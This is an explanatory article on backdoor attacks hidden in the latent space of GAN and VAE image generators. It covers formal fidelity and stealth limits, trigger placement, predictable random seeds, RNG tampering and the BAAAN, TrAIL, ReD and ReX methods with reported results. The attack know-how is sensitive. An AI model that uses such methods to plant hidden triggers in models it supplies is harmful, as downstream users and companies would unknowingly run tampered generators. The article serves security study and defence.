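# Backdoor attacks through the latent space of GANs and VAEs, and whether they carry over to diffusion models

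## Latent codes, generative models and backdoors

A generative model is a program that produces new images, sounds or text resembling its training data. Many image generators start from random numbers and produce a different picture when those numbers change. A backdoor in such a model is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into it and that only a secret input triggers. Since 2020 researchers have shown that the secret input can be a particular set of starting numbers.

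StyleGAN, Nvidia's face generator, turns a list of 512 random numbers into a convincing portrait of a person who does not exist. In *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) altered a copy of StyleGAN to draw a stop sign from one list chosen in advance. The copy still draws a face from any other list a user is likely to try, so a company could use it for months without noticing the change.

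Few users train a model like this themselves. According to Rawat and colleagues, training StyleGAN takes up to 40 days of GPU time, and a company without the hardware, data or specialists will probably download someone else's trained model. The supplier will have had the opportunity to tamper with it.

### How random numbers become a picture

The list of random numbers is called the latent code. Its entries usually come from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero, where about 95% of values fall between −2 and 2. The distribution that an ordinary user draws codes from is called the sampling distribution. A neural network then turns the code into a picture through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The result depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers; StyleGAN has about 26 million of them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower a score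 that measures how bad the output is, and the weights stay fixed afterwards.

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the score comes from a second network. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and police. The generator G takes a latent code z and returns an image. The discriminator D takes an image x and returns an estimate of the probability that x is a real image from the training data. Training alternates between the two networks, and both steps concern the same quantity:

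(average of log D(x) over real images) + (average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random codes)

Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to increase this quantity, which rises as the discriminator separates real from generated images more reliably, and adjusts the generator's weights to decrease it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, at the solution generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image.

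After training, the discriminator is no longer needed. The remaining generator is a function from codes to pictures, and in a basic GAN the same code always gives the same picture. Neighbouring codes tend to give similar pictures. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in small steps from one code to another, the generated handwritten digits changed shape gradually, for example from a 1 into a 5. But training uses averages over randomly drawn codes, not a check of each code, so an attacker who changes the picture only for a single code and a very small region around it barely changes those averages.

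A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns the same kind of function through compression. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, a survey by Sun, Zhu and colleagues of attacks on both designs, describes how a VAE works. An encoder takes an image and returns a distribution over latent variables, in practice a centre and a spread for each number in the code. A random draw from that distribution gives a code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. The training loss adds two terms, which measure how much the reconstruction differs from the original image and how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal.

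The second part of the score pulls the codes of real images into the region that a standard normal covers. Otherwise, they could be scattered anywhere, with useless gaps between them. A user can therefore draw a new code from the standard normal, without the encoder, and expect the decoder to produce a plausible new image. The decoder then works like a GAN generator, which is why the same attack method can work on both. A plain autoencoder lacks both the spread and the second part of the score. It compresses each image to a single code and is used to reconstruct images rather than generate new ones.

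A diffusion model also starts from random numbers, but it makes many passes through its network where a GAN makes one. Training adds random noise to a real image in small steps until only noise is left, and a network called the denoiser learns to estimate that noise. Generation reverses the process, starting from an array of pure noise called the initial noise. The denoiser estimates the noise to take out, the program removes a little of it, and the cycle repeats until an image emerges. In a text-to-image system, the user's prompt guides generation throughout, as *Semantic-Guided Latent Space Backdoor Attack* (Pan, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes.

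The initial noise in a diffusion model is the same size as the sample it becomes. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, that means 3,072 numbers, whereas the GAN that Rawat and colleagues used for pictures of that size needs a code of only 100 numbers.

Running all those passes on large pictures takes a lot of computation. A latent diffusion model reduces it by working on compressed codes, and therefore contains a VAE, which its makers train separately. In Stable Diffusion, the best-known example, the diffusion process produces a code and the VAE's decoder turns that code into the picture. The VAE also works on its own. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) passed 5,000 images through Stable Diffusion's encoder, added noise to the codes and decoded them without a denoiser or prompt, which produced visibly degraded versions of the same images. "The latent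 space of Stable Diffusion" can therefore mean the noisy array on which the denoiser works or the finished code that the VAE decodes, and anyone making a claim about attacks on it needs to specify which.

### Backdoors and inference-time attacks

In the StyleGAN case, the trigger is the secret list of 512 numbers and the target is the stop sign. In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) instead used a coloured square in the corner of the input image to trigger a backdoor in a plain autoencoder. In a text-to-image model, the trigger can be a phrase. A target can be one picture or a whole family of outputs, and it can look ordinary. For example, Rawat and colleagues imagine a model that produces anonymised data until the trigger makes it produce real personal information.

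The attacker has two aims, which Rawat and colleagues define formally. Write G\* for the altered generator and read "~" as "follows the distribution".

- Fidelity: G\*(Z\*) ~ P_target when Z\* ~ P_trigger. Codes from the trigger distribution give outputs from the target distribution.
- Stealth: G\*(Z) ~ P_data when Z ~ P_sample. Codes from the sampling distribution give outputs that look like the real data.

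In the stop sign example, the trigger and target distributions each consist of a single point. Experimenters often measure stealth by how much the backdoored model differs from the clean model without the trigger.

Someone has to supply the trigger code. An insider might control the codes after the victim has installed the model. An outsider might know or guess the seed, the starting number from which a computer calculates its supposedly random draws, and so predict which codes will come up. Rawat and colleagues argue that even an attacker with neither advantage can do damage, because a compliance officer who learned that a company's model could produce illegal images would shut it down at once and order a check of everything made with it. This kind of harm conflicts with the goal of stealth, though, because the attacker gains nothing until someone finds the backdoor or the attacker reveals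 it.

Unlike a backdoor, which changes the model's weights, an inference-time attack manipulates only the input to a finished model. Sun and colleagues describe an early one, by Pasquini and others, against GAN generators. The attacker draws an ordinary latent code, measures how far the resulting image is from the desired one, and adjusts the code in small steps to reduce the difference. A second term in the calculation keeps the code's mean, spread and higher statistical moments close to those of a random draw, so that the code can pass a defender's test of incoming codes.

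Replacing a suspect model file with an authentic copy removes a backdoor but does not stop an inference-time attack, which works on the authentic copy too. A backdoor can also make a model produce a picture it could not make before, whereas a search over latent codes can only find pictures the model could already make. Rawat and colleagues chose a cartoon devil's face as the target for their generators of digits and small photographs because clean models of that kind could not easily produce it.

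Writing on "latent-space attacks" often conflates backdoors with inference-time attacks. Pan and colleagues, for example, list among earlier latent-space backdoors a GAN attack that works "by modifying the generator's latent code to produce targeted outputs". On that description, the attack happens at inference time and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Steering a clean model with a modified latent code does not show that a backdoor can be hidden in the model.

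The phrase "latent backdoor" has a separate meaning in work on classifiers. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a backdoor that is dormant in a general-purpose model and survives when that model is retrained for a new task (transfer learning).

### Measuring fidelity and stealth

When the target is a single picture, fidelity is easy to measure with the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared pixel-by-pixel differences between the output and the target. An error of zero means a perfect copy. This error can also measure stealth. Salem and colleagues compare how well a clean and a backdoored autoencoder reconstruct ordinary images, and Rawat and colleagues compare the pictures that a clean and an altered generator make from the same ordinary codes.

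Mean squared error is an average over all pixels, so it does not show where the error lies. StyleGAN produces pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, replacing a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, enough for a small symbol, gives an error of at most about 0.001, because the patch covers one pixel in 1,024. Brightening the whole picture by 0.05 is harmless, and many viewers would not notice it, but it gives a larger error of 0.0025.

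Squared error also needs pictures in matching pairs. If the target is a family of pictures, or if the attacker has trained a new generator from scratch, there are no pairs to compare. Researchers then turn to the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced to compare two whole sets of images. An image-recognition network, Inception-v3, converts every image into a list of 2,048 numbers that describe its visual features. For each set one computes the mean m of these lists and their covariance C, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Then

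FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a table. A value of zero means that the two means and the two covariances agree, and lower is better. *MIND* (2026) describes FID as the de facto standard and gives the usual sample as 10,000 or 50,000 images.

FID is a reasonable test of a backdoor's stealth towards ordinary users, since a clumsy backdoor that spoils the normal output will raise it. But it is close to useless for detecting whether a backdoor is present. If the trigger is a single code, 50,000 random draws will almost certainly miss it, so the target won't be included in the calculation. Even if it were, one picture in 50,000 would move the mean by only one fifty-thousandth of its distance from the rest. Heusel and colleagues did check that FID rises when pictures from ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, are mixed into a set of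 celebrity faces, but the smallest share they tried was 25%.

FID also discards everything about the features except their mean and covariance. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, started with 512 small images of random noise and adjusted them until those two statistics came close to the values for real photographs. The results still look like noise. Their FID was 24.7, against 58.6 for 512 genuine photographs that Chen had held back. (FID runs high on sets this small, so only the comparison counts.)

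Vashist and colleagues took 10,000 real images from ImageNet, less than 1% of its 1.2 million training images, and computed their FID against the full set. The score was 4.13, which would normally be considered very strong. A generator could therefore reproduce a small part of its training data, miss the rest and still score well.

### From GANs and VAEs to diffusion models

GAN generators and VAE decoders are a simple setting for an attacker because one short code passes once through one network to produce a picture. A diffusion model starts from a much larger initial noise, applies a denoiser many times and usually also takes a prompt. Pan and colleagues argue that the earlier latent-space attacks do not suit Stable Diffusion because they manipulate individual codes or low-level patterns and neglect how the model connects images to meaning, so they may fail to give consistent, controllable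 triggers.

Diffusion models can carry backdoors. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls the subject "a new research hotspot" and introduces a benchmark for the many existing attacks and defences. The narrower open question is what the experiments on GANs and VAEs established about hiding a target behind a secret latent code, and how much of that holds for diffusion models.

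## What the mathematics allows an attacker to hide

Rawat and colleagues consider a company that gets a trained generator from a third party. The supplier could be almost anyone, since public "model zoos" offer trained models for download under open-source licences. An attacker who trains a backdoored generator from scratch needs the same data, hardware and skill as an honest developer. Altering a finished generator takes far fewer resources and may need no training data.

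Rawat and colleagues assume that the company can examine every weight in the model file, may hold some of the training data, and may have some idea of what a hidden target would look like. But it doesn't know the trigger and can't train its own generator.

The attacker has two aims, fidelity on trigger codes and stealth on ordinary ones. Both are exact conditions on distributions, which a real attack only approximates. The exact conditions still limit what an attacker can do, and Rawat and colleagues state these limits in two propositions.

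The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that has probability one or, loosely, the set of places where its outcomes can fall. If a distribution always returns the same code, its support is that single point. The support of a standard normal is the whole space, because a random draw has some chance of landing in any ball of codes, however small or remote.

### How many triggers, and how rare

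The first condition in Proposition 1 is that the trigger set must have at least as many points as the target set. A generator is a function, so each code gives only one picture, and an attacker who wants ten different targets needs at least ten trigger codes.

(Infinite sets call for some care. An endless numbered list of codes can produce pictures that crowd arbitrarily close to every point of a continuous range. The support, being closed, then takes in the entire range, which has more points than the list. The claim holds if one counts only the points that carry the probability.)

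The rest of Proposition 1 concerns targets that do not overlap with normal data, such as a stop sign among faces. In that case the trigger set must have probability zero under ordinary sampling. Suppose it had some probability p above zero. Every code in the set gives a target, so ordinary sampling would produce targets with probability at least p. But stealth requires ordinary outputs to follow the data distribution, which gives targets probability zero. So p must be zero. (Fidelity guarantees that every code in a finite trigger set gives a target. For an infinite set one also needs the generator to be continuous, as standard neural networks are.)

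A trigger with probability zero can still be an ordinary code, because a normal distribution gives probability zero to every single code, including the one it has just produced. An infinite set of codes can also have probability zero. In one of their designs, Rawat and colleagues use all codes of 100 numbers whose first 50 are exactly 0. The other 50 vary freely, so different triggers can produce different targets.

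### Why the target leaks into neighbouring codes

A continuous generator cannot jump from a face to a stop sign. As the code moves towards the trigger, the picture has to pass through something in between. Proposition 2 turns this into a statement about the detection probability, which is the chance that an ordinary random code gives a picture outside the support of the data. It assumes that the trigger lies within the support of the sampling distribution and that every target differs from every normal picture by at least some distance ε > 0. The detection probability is then above zero, for these reasons:

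1. Take any trigger code z\*. Its picture is a target, so it lies at least ε from every normal picture.
2. Because G\* is continuous, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every code within δ of z\* gives a picture less than ε from that target.
3. None of those pictures can be normal data, since all normal data lie at least ε away.
4. Since z\* is in the support of the sampling distribution, a random code has some chance of falling within δ of it.

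Perfect stealth means a detection probability of exactly zero. So a continuous generator with a clearly different target can't achieve both perfect fidelity and perfect stealth, even if its trigger set has probability zero.

An attacker can get around this by dropping one of the assumptions. A program can contain an explicit branch that returns the target if the code is the trigger and otherwise runs the clean generator. This is discontinuous and achieves both aims exactly, but anyone who can read the program will see the branch. A supplier could also prescribe an unusual sampling distribution with a hole around the trigger, which Rawat and colleagues treat as a red flag. Or the target could lie among the normal data, like a real person's record among invented ones, leaving no gap ε.

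Even if a defender has some chance of sampling a backdoor's output, finding a strange picture does not by itself show that the generator is backdoored, because clean generators also produce bad pictures. Real data often come in separate clusters, and a continuous generator has to cross the space between them. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that such a generator must sometimes produce samples that belong to no cluster. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020) gives an upper bound on the share of good samples. For a fixed generator, this bound falls towards zero as the number of clusters it covers grows.

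### How small the leak can be

Under Proposition 2, the leak must be above zero, but in high dimensions it can be very small. In an example from Rawat and colleagues, every number in the trigger code is positive, and the target has spread so far that every code with all positive entries gives an abnormal picture. Each entry of a random code is positive with probability ½, independently of the others, so all d entries are positive with probability 2⁻ᵈ. Rawat and colleagues work with d = 128, but most of their experiments use 100-number codes, for which the probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A defender generating a billion pictures a second would wait about 40 trillion years on average for the first abnormal one.

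The example is only an illustration and does not estimate how far a real backdoor's effects spread. The region is so improbable because a code must meet many independent conditions to be in it. If the abnormal pictures appeared whenever the first 20 entries were positive, regardless of the other 80, the probability would be 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and random sampling could find them.

The attacker's way of keeping the leak small is to make the picture change very abruptly around the trigger. The standard measure of abruptness is the Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number for which

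‖G\*(z) − G\*(z′)‖ ≤ L ‖z − z′‖

for all pairs of codes, or, for a local constant, for all pairs in some neighbourhood. A large L allows a small step in the code to make a large change in the picture. It follows that every code within ε/L of the trigger gives an abnormal picture. *Membership Model Inversion Attacks for Deep Networks* (2019) uses the same inequality to show that a generator must leave some unused space between the codes of two distinct groups of images.

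Raising L shrinks this unavoidable ball, and in 100 dimensions, halving the ball's radius divides its volume by 2¹⁰⁰. A ball of radius 1 around a typical random code already has a probability of only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰². A high L makes a small leak possible, but training still has to produce one.

A very narrow backdoor may fail to respond if a program rounds the trigger code before it reaches the generator. A defender can also look for places where tiny changes of input have outsized effects, though clean generators have such places too. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved that GANs and VAEs need a large Lipschitz constant to reproduce well-separated clusters. For two equally common normal clusters with spread σ and centres a distance D apart, that constant must be at least σ exp(D²/8σ²). The bound falls as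 one cluster becomes rarer, and a target produced by a single code is about as rare as a cluster can get. The bound therefore does not force a backdoor to be steep, and the attacker makes it steep for stealth.

### Where to put the trigger

Nearly all random codes in 100 dimensions have about the same length, which is the square root of the sum of their squared entries. Each squared entry averages 1, so the sum is about 100 and the length is about 10. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) reports that the standard deviation of the length is below 1, so random codes form a thin shell around an almost empty middle. Any two codes are also nearly at right angles, as *Improving the Generation of VAEs with High Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025) explains, so they are about 14 apart.

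Rawat and colleagues consider three places for a trigger: a random code on the shell, the zero vector at the centre, and a vector with every entry equal to 100. To compare them, suppose that every code within a distance of 7 from the trigger also produces the target.

| Trigger | Length | Usual distance to a random code | Share of random codes within 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical random code | 10 | 14 | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
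| Zero vector | 0 | 10 | about 4 in a million |
| Every entry 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | effectively zero |

If the attacker chooses a typical random code as the trigger, it will pass any test of its length or statistics. Training the model is difficult, though, because the surrounding codes must still produce ordinary pictures, so the output has to change sharply near the trigger.

The normal distribution has its highest density at the zero vector, yet random codes almost never fall near it, because there is so little space near the centre compared with further out. A clean generator therefore gets almost no training in this region. In *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models*, Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017) moved in a straight line between codes on opposite sides of the centre and got garbage in the middle. An attacker's backdoor near zero is therefore somewhat harder to spot, since a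 clean generator can also produce strange pictures there.

But the centre is equally close to codes in every direction, and people do use codes near it. A common way to blend two pictures is to average their codes, and the average of two random codes has a length of about 7. The spill-over in the table would affect only four in a million random codes, but nearly half of these averages. The zero vector is also one of the first codes a suspicious inspector would try.

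When all hundred entries are 100, accidental discovery is practically impossible. Proposition 2 still applies in theory, because a normal distribution gives every range of values some probability, but it may not apply on a computer. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) describes the Box–Muller method, a standard way to turn uniform random integers into normally distributed numbers. With 64-bit integers, its formula cannot give a finite value above about 9.4, so it can never produce an entry of 100.

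However, a trigger this far out is conspicuous, and any check on the length of incoming codes will stop it. Rawat and colleagues warn that it may also leave abnormal weights in the generator's first layers. In their trials, two of the three attack methods worked at all three trigger placements.

### Who can set the backdoor off

The choice of trigger also depends on what the attacker can control after the company installs the generator. An insider who supplies the whole code can use any trigger, including the vector of 100s.

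Controlling part of the code can be enough to trigger a backdoor. Salem and colleagues trained GANs to respond when the last number in the code is −100, whatever the others are. Infinitely many codes meet this condition, so the backdoor can produce a different target picture for each setting of the remaining numbers. But the −100 gives the code a length of at least 100, so a length check would catch it as easily as the vector of 100s.

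An attacker who cannot alter the latent code may still be able to predict it from the random seed. If the attacker knows which seed the company will start from, they can compute, for example, the fiftieth code it will draw and make that code the trigger before delivering the model. The company is then certain to reach the trigger on its fiftieth draw, even though the trigger has probability zero under the normal distribution.

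An attacker may be able to learn the seed easily. Rawat and colleagues suggest that the attacker could publish the model with sample code that already sets the seed. This would look normal, because the sample code for the genuine StyleGAN also sets it. Prabhu and colleagues found that some major machine-learning frameworks derive seeds from a fixed string or from the system clock.

Other programs choose seeds from a limited range. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) found that some popular tools for generating images with diffusion models picked seeds only from 0 to 100,000. Others relied on the software library PyTorch, which uses only 32 bits of the seed when it generates noise on a CPU, allowing at most about 4.3 billion starting points.

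The same limit would apply to a GAN that gets its codes in this way, and it changes what the two propositions imply in practice. The first code after seeding comes from a finite list rather than a continuous space. If the attacker chooses the trigger from a list of 100,000 codes, the target will appear about once in every 100,000 freshly seeded pictures, even if the attacker does nothing more. The defender can also search the list by generating a picture from each seed. This is trivial for 100,000 seeds, and even 4.3 billion would take only about 50 days at a thousand pictures a second.

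An attacker can also tamper with the source of the random numbers. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes a supply-chain attack that gives a diffusion model a random number generator with a fixed seed. Statistical tests may not reveal such tampering. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), an attack that flipped selected bits in a source of normally distributed random numbers was very hard to detect with a standard test suite at its default settings. The well-known remedy for predictable seeds, taken from cryptography, is to keep the seed secret, choose it from a very large range and replace it often.

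### Harm from a target that nobody triggers

Rawat and colleagues maintain that even if the attacker controls nothing and can predict nothing, the hidden target can still do serious damage once the company learns of it. If the company had used the generator's pictures to train other models, it might have to guarantee that those pictures included no targets. If it couldn't, it might have to scrap those models and notify its customers. Rawat and colleagues expect this to happen but cite no case in which it has.

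The rarity that hides the backdoor from a search also makes past output very unlikely to contain the target, provided the company drew its codes from a trustworthy random source. If it drew a million codes, the chance that even one fell in a region of probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. A company that kept its seeds can also regenerate every picture and check for the target. Contamination is a serious worry mainly where the company kept no records, where the attacker may have influenced the seeds, or where the target looks so much like ordinary data that inspection would miss it.

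It is also not enough to show that a model *could* produce something unwanted, because clean models can too. StyleGAN converts each code into an inner list of 512 numbers and feeds that same list into 18 points of the network. Rawat and colleagues note that a clean model fed 18 different lists instead can reproduce a wide range of images quite unlike its training data. This never happens in ordinary use, whereas a backdoor can respond to an ordinary code. Someone also put the backdoor there on purpose, which is a good reason to stop trusting the supplier and discard the file.

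The argument is much stronger when merely possessing the target is a problem. If the target is an illegal image or a real person's medical record, the model file contains it in recoverable form, and anyone who learns the trigger's 100 numbers can extract it. The company then holds material it may have no right to hold, even if the trigger is never sampled.

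## Experiments that plant a backdoor in a GAN

Propositions 1 and 2 limit what a backdoored generator can do, but they do not show that training can produce one. The evidence that it can comes mostly from two studies. In October 2020, Salem and colleagues introduced BAAAN, which they describe as the first backdoor attack on GANs. In August 2021, Rawat and colleagues introduced three more methods, which they tested on small image generators and then on two larger models.

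### BAAAN's second discriminator

An attacker who uses BAAAN trains the generator from scratch. To make a triggered code, z_bd, the attacker draws an ordinary code z and replaces its last number with −100.

During training the generator faces two discriminators. The usual one, D, learns to tell real images in the normal dataset from pictures that the generator makes from ordinary codes. An extra one, D_bd, learns to tell images of the target from pictures that the generator makes from triggered codes. Training adjusts the generator's weights to increase

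½ × (average of log D(G(z))) + ½ × (average of log D_bd(G(z_bd)))

The left half rises when pictures from ordinary codes look like normal data, and the right half rises when pictures from triggered codes look like the target, which can be a single picture or a whole dataset.

An extreme value such as −100 probably makes the backdoor easier to learn. The generator's first layer multiplies each entry by a weight and adds the results, so an entry of −100 can outweigh the others and act as a switch. The generator does not have to fit the target among the codes that users actually draw.

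Salem and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and CelebA (celebrity faces). In the main test, each target was a subset of the normal data: digits 0 to 4 for MNIST; cars, birds and planes for CIFAR-10; and female faces for CelebA. On ordinary codes, the backdoored generators had FIDs of 4.4 on MNIST (0.8% worse than a clean GAN), 8.7 on CIFAR-10 (1.25% better) and 5.5 on CelebA (about 2% better). On triggered codes, their FIDs were somewhat worse than those of clean GANs making the same kinds of picture.

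These targets were easy because a generator that can already produce all ten digits only has to stop producing five of them. The GANs also took a class label as input, so a user of the clean model could get similar images by choosing the labels.

A harder test used a CIFAR-10 generator with MNIST as its target. The generator produced images of objects from ordinary codes and handwritten digits from triggered ones. Its FID was 8.7 on ordinary codes and 4.6 on triggered codes, which Salem and colleagues report as 1.6% and 3.4% worse than clean GANs. This is the study's strongest result because the two kinds of image are very different and a single number in the code switches between them.

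The percentages deserve little weight. An FID of 8.7 is 1.25% better than a clean CIFAR-10 GAN in one test and 1.6% worse in the other, so the clean baselines must have differed by more than the effect being studied.

Salem and colleagues also tried a single picture as the target on all three datasets. The mean squared error between the target and the triggered output was approximately zero.

### Why data poisoning and a bypass fall short

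If an attacker mixes target pictures into the training data instead of using a second discriminator, ordinary users will see the targets. A GAN trained well on n normal images and p targets should reproduce the mixture, so a share p/(p + n) of all its pictures will be targets, with nothing linking them to a secret code.

Rawat and colleagues found that the generator did not produce the target reasonably well until targets made up at least 10% of the training data. A small share might escape notice, but at 10% a user could expect about one in ten generated images to be a target. Training also became unstable.

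The opposite shortcut is a computation bypass, an explicit branch that sends trigger codes to a second generator and all other codes to the clean one. The attacker needs a finished clean generator and a generator for the targets, but not the original training data. The branch is easy to spot in the model file, but much more dangerous when a company rents access to a generator over the internet and never receives the file. Checking the outputs would then almost certainly not reveal it.

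BAAAN avoids both problems, but Rawat and colleagues object that it needs a full training run, careful handling of two discriminators, and the original training data. It also works only on GANs and has no setting for balancing fidelity against stealth. They designed their own methods to remove some or all of these limits.

### TrAIL, ReD and ReX

All three methods train the altered generator G\* to reduce one quantity:

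stealth loss + λ × fidelity loss

The fidelity loss is the same in each. For a single trigger code and a single target picture it is

‖G\*(z_trigger) − x_target‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of the two pictures. The number λ sets how much the target counts against normal behaviour. The methods differ in the stealth loss and in which weights they train.

TrAIL (training with adversarial loss) trains a generator from scratch. Its stealth loss is the loss an honest developer would use, which for a GAN comes from an ordinary discriminator. TrAIL adds only a penalty for failing to produce the attacker's target. An attacker could apply this penalty for as little as one pass through the data, but Rawat and colleagues applied it throughout training.

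ReD (retraining with distillation) starts from a finished clean generator G and makes a copy, G\*, to retrain. Its stealth loss is the average of

‖G\*(z) − G(z)‖²

over ordinary random codes. At each step the program draws some codes, runs both generators on them, and penalises the copy for any difference. The clean generator provides the correct answers, and random codes cost nothing, so the attacker can do without the training data. To disturb the file less, the attacker can retrain only some of the layers or add a penalty for moving far from the original weights.

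ReX (retraining with expansion) also starts from a finished generator, but leaves all its weights frozen and adds new units beside the old ones. Suppose that two consecutive layers turn an input x into

h = σ(W₁x + b₁), then y = σ(W₂h + b₂)

where the W's are tables of weights, the b's are fixed offsets called biases, and σ is a simple non-linear function. ReX computes a second set of values from the same input and adds them in at the end:

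h\* = σ(W₁\*x + b₁\*), then y = σ(W₂h + b₂ + W₂\*h\* + b₂\*)

Training changes only the starred weights and biases. If the added part W₂\*h\* + b₂\* equals zero, the layers give exactly the clean output. The new units therefore have to learn a correction that is close to zero for ordinary codes but, when the input is the trigger, turns the picture into the target. With more than two layers, blocks of zeros in the weight matrices keep the old and new values separate until the last expanded layer. ReX uses the same stealth loss as ReD.

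ReX resembles the computation bypass, with the extra path built into standard layers. Someone who inspects the weights can detect ReX from its blocks of zeros. ReD leaves the architecture unchanged.

| Method | Starting point | What the attacker needs | What keeps ordinary output normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Scratch | Training data and training method | Ordinary training, on mixed data |
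| BAAAN | Scratch | Training data and training method | A discriminator for normal data |
| TrAIL | Scratch | Training data and training method | The ordinary training loss |
| Computation bypass | Finished generator | The generator, and another for the targets | The untouched clean generator |
| ReD | Finished generator | The generator | Comparison with the clean copy |
| ReX | Finished generator | The generator | Frozen weights and comparison with the clean copy |

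### A devil among digits and small photographs

For the main comparison, Rawat and colleagues attacked DCGANs, a widely used and fairly simple type of image GAN. One generated 28×28-pixel MNIST digits and another 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 photographs. Each took a code of 100 numbers and had more than 2.3 million parameters. The target was the cartoon devil's face, and the trigger was a code drawn at random from the sampling distribution. They repeated each attack with five different triggers and averaged the results.

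ReD retrained every layer, and ReX doubled the size of all the internal layers. The generator's final step squashes its raw output into the permitted range of brightness, and training signals pass poorly through it. For ReD and ReX, Rawat and colleagues therefore converted the devil into the raw values that would produce it and compared the outputs before that step.

They measured fidelity by target distortion, the squared difference between the triggered output and the devil, summed over the pixels. They used FID to measure the quality of ordinary output. For ReD and ReX, they could also compute expected distortion, the average squared difference between the pictures that the altered and clean generators produce from the same ordinary code. An expected distortion of zero would mean perfect stealth. They could not compute it for BAAAN and TrAIL, which produce new generators with no clean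 counterpart to compare code by code.

| Generator | MNIST target distortion | MNIST FID | MNIST expected distortion | CIFAR-10 target distortion | CIFAR-10 FID | CIFAR-10 expected distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 7.68 | 0 | – | 51.43 | 0 |
| BAAAN | 0.143 | 9.71 | – | 1.023 | 54.31 | – |
| TrAIL | 0.156 | 7.88 | – | 2.261 | 53.56 | – |
| ReD | 0.008 | 7.04 | 0.110 | 0.0029 | 51.52 | 1.313 |
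| ReX | 0.407 | 6.98 | 0.005 or 0.0839 | 0.0030 | 51.63 | 0.0028 |

All four methods reproduced the devil closely, with a distortion between 0.003 and 2.3. By comparison, the closest picture that a search found in a clean generator had a distortion of about 821 on MNIST and 263 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as the size of these numbers implies, a distortion of 2.3 means that pixels typically differ by about 1.4% of the brightness range, which few people would notice.

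The fidelity ranking in the table is less meaningful than it appears, because Rawat and colleagues stopped training once fidelity passed a threshold. The gap between 0.008 and 0.407 may partly reflect when each run stopped.

Some of the differences in FID may also be noise. ReD and ReX seem to have improved the MNIST generator, lowering its FID from 7.68 to about 7, though there is no reason to expect a backdoor to do this. ReX's ordinary pictures are almost identical to the clean generator's, so most of this change probably comes from the random samples used to compute each FID. A difference of 0.7 could then be noise, and so could TrAIL's increase of 0.2. BAAAN's increase of 2.0 looks more substantial, although two GANs trained from scratch can also differ by chance.

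The BAAAN row reports the result closest to an independent replication of Salem and colleagues. A different group used their method on a different GAN with a different target, and the generator again learned both its normal task and the backdoor. But its FID was about 27% worse than a clean generator's on MNIST and 6% worse on CIFAR-10, whereas Salem and colleagues found changes of about 2% or less.

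Rawat and colleagues report two different values for ReX's expected distortion on MNIST. Their main comparison gives 0.005, while their table on trigger placement gives 0.0839 for what should be the same experiment. Both values are below ReD's 0.11, so ReX disturbs ordinary digits less, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. ReD's distortion is 22 times as large by the first value and 1.3 times as large by the second. On CIFAR-10 the two tables agree, and ReD's distortion is more than 400 times that of ReX.

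The pictures around the trigger fit the prediction that a stealthy backdoor must be steep. Rawat and colleagues moved the code along an arc through the trigger and looked at the output. The altered generators drew ordinary digits until the code was very close to the trigger, quickly switched to drawing the devil, and went back to digits on the other side.

### Changing λ and moving the trigger

A larger λ puts more weight on the target, so it should improve fidelity and reduce stealth. Rawat and colleagues found this pattern when they varied λ from 0.001 to 1,000, with TrAIL and ReD generally more sensitive to λ than ReX. Any value between 1 and 100 gave an effective attack, and they used 1 in the other DCGAN tests. They think the attacks tolerate this range because the generators have many parameters, and they expect smaller models to need more careful tuning.

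An attacker doesn't need much skill to find a workable setting. The documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing attacks and defences, lists TrAIL and ReD as ready-made classes in the *art.attacks.poisoning* module. For ReD, the user supplies a generator, a trigger and a target. The default λ is 0.1, below the range that Rawat and colleagues recommend, although the software may scale the loss differently.

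Where the attacker puts the trigger matters much more for TrAIL than for the retraining methods. With the zero vector as the trigger, TrAIL's FID on MNIST rose from 7.9 to 277.5, so the attack ruined the ordinary digits. On CIFAR-10 the target distortion was 256.76, hardly better than that of the closest picture a clean generator could make. Rawat and colleagues tried other values of λ without finding an acceptable compromise.

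One likely reason is that the zero vector contributes nothing to the first layer, which then returns only its biases. A generator trained from scratch has to learn this exception while it is still learning to generate images.

Rawat and colleagues also describe TrAIL's fidelity as poor with the vector of 100s, but the problem is much milder. The target distortion was 1.7 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, and the FIDs were slightly better than with random triggers.

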